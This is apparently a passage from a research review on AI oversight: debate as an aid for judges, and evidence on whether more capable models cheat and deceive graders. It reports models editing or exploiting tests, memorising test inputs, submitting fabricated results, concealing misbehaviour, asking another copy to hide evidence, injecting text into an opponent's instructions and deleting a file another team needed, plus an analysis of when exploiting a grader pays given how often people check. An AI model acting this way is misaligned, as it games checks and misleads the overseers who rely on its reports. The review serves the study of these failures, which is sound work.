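Combining several people's judgments worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to confident participants in a group vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time but made up only about 28% of the total. A developer could use these high-confidence judgments for training and send the rest to someone better informed.

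Jain and colleagues also tried a short form of debate, with one AI-written argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This neither helped nor harmed their raters, who could also search the web. Carro and colleagues' participants relied mainly on the debate, so debate may be most useful to people who have no other way to check.

Debate was less reliable for AI judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance. Developers who replace human raters with a cheap model judge therefore cannot assume that debate will help it as it helped people. Nobody had trained these debaters to win, so the results also don't show what would happen if a policy learned over thousands of training steps which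 arguments a judge finds convincing.

The closest evidence on how oversight changes with capability comes from games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper on using debate to score answers, describes earlier work that measured how often an overseer succeeds in four games, including debate and the search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it was checking became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill between the two.

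## Do more capable models cheat and deceive their graders more?

Cheating rises with model capability on some benchmarks and falls on others, and a developer's training methods seem to matter at least as much as the model's capability. But more capable models have more ways to cheat, and some recent models have also concealed what they did.

Cheating here means winning a grader's approval in a way that the task forbids, such as editing the tests. Deception is a narrower term for a false report by a model whose own reasoning or answers show that it recognises the report as false. Steinhardt's definition, described earlier, doesn't require this recognition. A model that submits a program that only looks up the expected answers has cheated, whatever it thought it was doing. If it also notes in its reasoning that the program doesn't solve the problem, then claims in its final message that it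 does, it has deceived its user as well.

### What test scripts can tell us about learned objectives

Most of the figures below come from tasks that a program grades, often by running tests on code. A test script is not a learned objective, so its loopholes, like those in the hand-written rewards described earlier, fit neither of the two failures exactly. A model can also often read the tests, whereas a policy in RLHF can't inspect the reward model. Being able to see the tests may make cheating much more common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on tasks where it could see the whole scoring function as on tasks where it usually couldn't. The first set of tasks was also harder and ran on different software, so visibility may not be the only cause.

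The tendency to seek the grader's approval at the user's expense probably carries over to tasks that no program scores. METR expects something similar wherever developers use reinforcement learning. On those tasks, a model would try to convince the judge that its answer is good. The rates don't carry over because, unlike a loophole in a script, a trick that sways a reward model or a person may not work every time.

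### Benchmarks that disagree

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that stronger models cheated more on programming problems whose tests had been changed to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to return 2 where a test expects 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and report faulty tests, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating.

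On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when a single test was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it cheated 2.9% of the time. Across the eight models, those that did better on the original software tasks generally cheated more on the impossible versions. Among Anthropic's models, however, the newer and more capable ones cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

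Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each separate feature, while hidden tests used several features together. The researchers measured reward hacking as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

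All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between the two pass rates. But the 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, so a stronger model given a much longer task could still have a larger gap.

But a gap doesn't always mean cheating. One agent clearly cheated, producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. An agent that honestly wrote every feature but couldn't make them work together would also have a large gap. So some of the stronger models' advantage may come from better programming rather than greater honesty.

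Cheating rates vary much more in the newest comparison. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released at about the same time, cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results, gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

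Gray Swan's averages cover 25 scenarios and many kinds of behaviour, including actions that cross a boundary without fooling any scorer. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in either direction. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, it reviewed five models' attempts at hacking exercises, in which a model must find a hidden string without breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the results:

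| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about ±3 percentage points. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI used a language model to detect the cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds.

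To avoid uncertain detection, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added loopholes to 21 text-based games and had a program record each time a model used one. Each of the twelve models played several games in a row, and the models' average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5% of these sequences. From their results, we calculate a correlation of 0.33 between how often a model cheated and how often it won without cheating. With only twelve models, that could be chance, and it drops to 0.08 if we leave out the weakest player. A model's behaviour also varied with the type of cheat. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the solution, but it exploited bugs in the games' code in 28% of sequences.

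### Ability, inclination and need

Some of this disagreement may come from what the benchmarks measure. A model that can solve a task honestly has less need to cheat. If it can't, it still has to find a cheat that works and be inclined to use it. As a rough approximation,

cheating rate = share of tasks it can't solve × chance of finding a cheat × chance of using it

The following made-up figures show what can happen when only ability changes. All three models use half of the cheats they find.

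| Model | Tasks it can't solve | Finds a cheat | Uses it | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Strong | 10% | 95% | 50% | about 5% |

Cheating rises and then falls as the models improve. If the tasks were impossible, the rates would be 5%, 40% and about 48%, and cheating would seem to increase steadily with capability across the same three models. This could be one reason why ImpossibleBench found a rise where other tests found none. The formula is a simplification, since models sometimes cheat on tasks they could have solved.

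Several results support the idea that models cheat more when they need to. Roth and colleagues made three of their games harder in steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses, and most models cheated more at each step. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A strong model's low rate of cheating may therefore last only while its tasks are fairly easy for it, and developers tend to give stronger models harder work.

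Models can only cheat in ways they are capable of. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that models from before 2024 could not have carried out many of the recent cheats even if they had tried. If so, cheating should jump when models become able to do it, but the post leaves open how further improvement would affect it. Better tools also create opportunities to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an agent that can write and run code can complete tasks in many new ways that its designers did not intend.

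A model's inclination to cheat can change a great deal while its ability stays the same. When Zhong and colleagues replaced a loosely worded prompt with one that told the model to stop and report faulty tests, cheating on one set of short problems fell from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from over 85% to 33% for o3. On the larger software tasks, letting the model flag a problem and hand it to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

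Instructions not to cheat don't always work so well. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises with three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall cheating rate dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more often under a stricter prompt than under a looser one.

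Seeing another agent cheat can have an even stronger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated before they saw anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. This increase partly reflects ability, because a teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to do it. To isolate inclination, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most also copied one marked as rejected. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated, so rejection did little to prevent cheating. The inclination also carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to copy. There, 70% of agents who had previously seen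 an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not.

### Why comparing models does not isolate capability

Models that differ in ability usually also differ in training, so Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples of good answers, cheated in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the initial training to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train and test a small machine learning model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted invented test results with an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

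This comparison suggests that later training matters a lot, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference, because R1-Zero also lacked the training on good answers that might have discouraged cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated in the same test.

There are good reasons, however, to suspect that reinforcement learning makes models cheat more. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that it teaches models to persist, look for unusual solutions and try unlikely ones when nothing else works. If some training tasks also have faulty scoring, reinforcement learning rewards cheating directly. If so, the same training could make models both more capable and more inclined to cheat, even if capability itself had no effect on cheating. AISI concluded from its five models that training methods, including training for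 good behaviour, strongly affect how often a model cheats.

Cheating also distorts the measurement of capability itself. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

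| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

Models that cheat a lot look more capable if researchers count cheating as success and less capable if they count it as failure, so either choice can create an apparent relationship between cheating and capability. The effect can be large in ordinary benchmarks too. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but only 26.1% without cheating. ImpossibleBench ranks models by their scores on the original programming tasks, which may include some undetected cheats. SpecBench avoids this particular problem by ranking models with a separate exam.

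Rates from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found that organisations use different procedures, judges and numbers of attempts. Small changes to the test environment can affect these rates more than the choice of model does. When Thaman removed some of the opportunities to cheat, the exploit rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks.

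### Cheats that models recognise

METR's 2025 work on o3 shows that misunderstanding the task does not fully explain why models cheat, so better understanding may not be enough to stop it. In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3 instead wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed. METR then asked ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently said its actions matched what the user wanted.

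Explicitly telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on a task where METR tried four additions to the prompt, with 20 attempts for each. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 attempts. METR acknowledges that the model could probably tell the scenario was artificial.

These cases involve recognition but little deception. o3's cheating misled the scoring program, but the model described its methods openly in its reasoning and in code comments, and it admitted the problem when asked. A person who read the work would usually have noticed the cheating.

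Models tested in 2026 were less forthcoming. AISI found that models did not reliably acknowledge their cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which would not count as deception. In other cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. It is often impossible, however, to check whether a model recognized that it was cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. A definition of deception that requires visible signs that the model recognized its cheating will therefore miss some cases, and will miss more as models write down less of their reasoning.

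METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tendencies to cheat and conceal misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's documentation, quoted by R&D World, that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these problems. It would worry more if later models showed far fewer of them, because training might have taught those models to avoid detection rather than to behave well.

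If developers hold back the models that deceive most, deception rates for released models can fall even if training a more capable model has become more likely to produce deception. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate in Gray Swan's tests may reflect better training, this kind of selection, or both. METR's concern about undetected cheating also applies to that rate.

### Learning to predict the grader

Before a model can deliberately exploit a grader, it has to predict what the grader will accept. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tracked how this ability develops during training. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and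 what could explain any difference.

The abilities appeared in stages:

1. At about step 27, the model began to judge whether a program was correct.
2. At about step 47, it began to predict whether the tests would accept it.
3. At about step 103, it began to explain how a wrong program could pass.
4. At about step 164, its own cheating became frequent.

By the end, the model's programs passed 86% of the incomplete tests but 12% of the complete tests, down from a peak of 49% around step 100.

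The model's reasoning about cheating programs also changed. At step 40, it argued in 82% of cases that the program was correct and acknowledged in 11% that it was wrong. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. Much of the early behaviour looks like a mistake or a rationalisation, while the later behaviour is cheating that the model recognises.

A model can use its ability to predict the grader to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the user, but this ability also seems to contribute to cheating. When the researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with it, the cheating rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming hardly changed. The intervention also made the model fail more of the tests, so it is not a solution as it stands.

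The researchers then changed the tests partway through training without telling the model. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model shifted to the remaining one. Within 60 steps, it used that loophole in 49% to 61% of attempts, depending on which one they had left open. When they switched to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes almost as well as before. After 80 steps, they brought back the faulty tests, and frequent cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This further supports Gleave's concern that temporary errors can have lasting effects.

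Larger models learned these skills more readily. A 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly developed them and cheated in only 8% of attempts, far less often than the larger versions. This is some of the best evidence that capability itself increases cheating, because the models came from one family and had the same training. But that training rewarded cheating whenever it worked, so the experiment shows what larger models can learn from a faulty grader. It doesn't show how they behave when developers also train them not to cheat.

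Released agents also reason about their graders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that many of the agents had jointly studied how an automated scorer worked, though they were partly mistaken about what it checked.

### When a model can aim at either flaw

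A model that can predict its grader doesn't need trial and error to find the grader's flaws. It can work out which answer would score well, whether because of a reward model's error or a mistake that people share. The same skill would then produce both adversarial inputs and outputs that exploit systematic bias.

Which one pays better depends on who checks the work. Suppose an adversarial input scores 9 if no person reads it and 1 if a rater does, while a persuasive falsehood scores 7 either way. If raters read a share a of the outputs, the adversarial input scores on average

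9 × (1 − a) + 1 × a = 9 − 8a

This is more than 7 only if a is below 25%. A model that reasoned this way would exploit the reward model when people rarely checked and the raters when people checked often. Checks by experts would also make the falsehood less attractive. The failure developers see would then depend on their oversight as well as the model's capability.

Fixing one flaw might lead the model to exploit the other, just as the Qwen model turned to the third loophole after two were closed. But all three loopholes were in a test script, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would switch from fooling a reward model to fooling people.

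The failures are also harder to tell apart in more complex work. Zhong and colleagues found that language models checking for cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. If people have similar difficulty, they could miss an exploit in a long answer that they would reject in a short one, and the two-step test would then class the exploit as human error.

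A model would show signs of aiming at its grader if it wrote text to influence a model judge instead of to help the user. The planted-bias experiment described earlier comes close, because the policy learned to praise its own answers when the judge gave a bonus for praise. But training could have reinforced that habit without the model working out how the judge would respond.

Roth and colleagues tested whether models would try to influence another model more directly, although the target was an opponent and not a judge. In some of their two-player games, a model could insert text into its opponent's instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 31.4% of sequences, GLM-5.1 in 5.7%, and three other models in 2.9% each. Seven models never did it. Those seven included o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which won slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro across the whole benchmark when they played without cheating.
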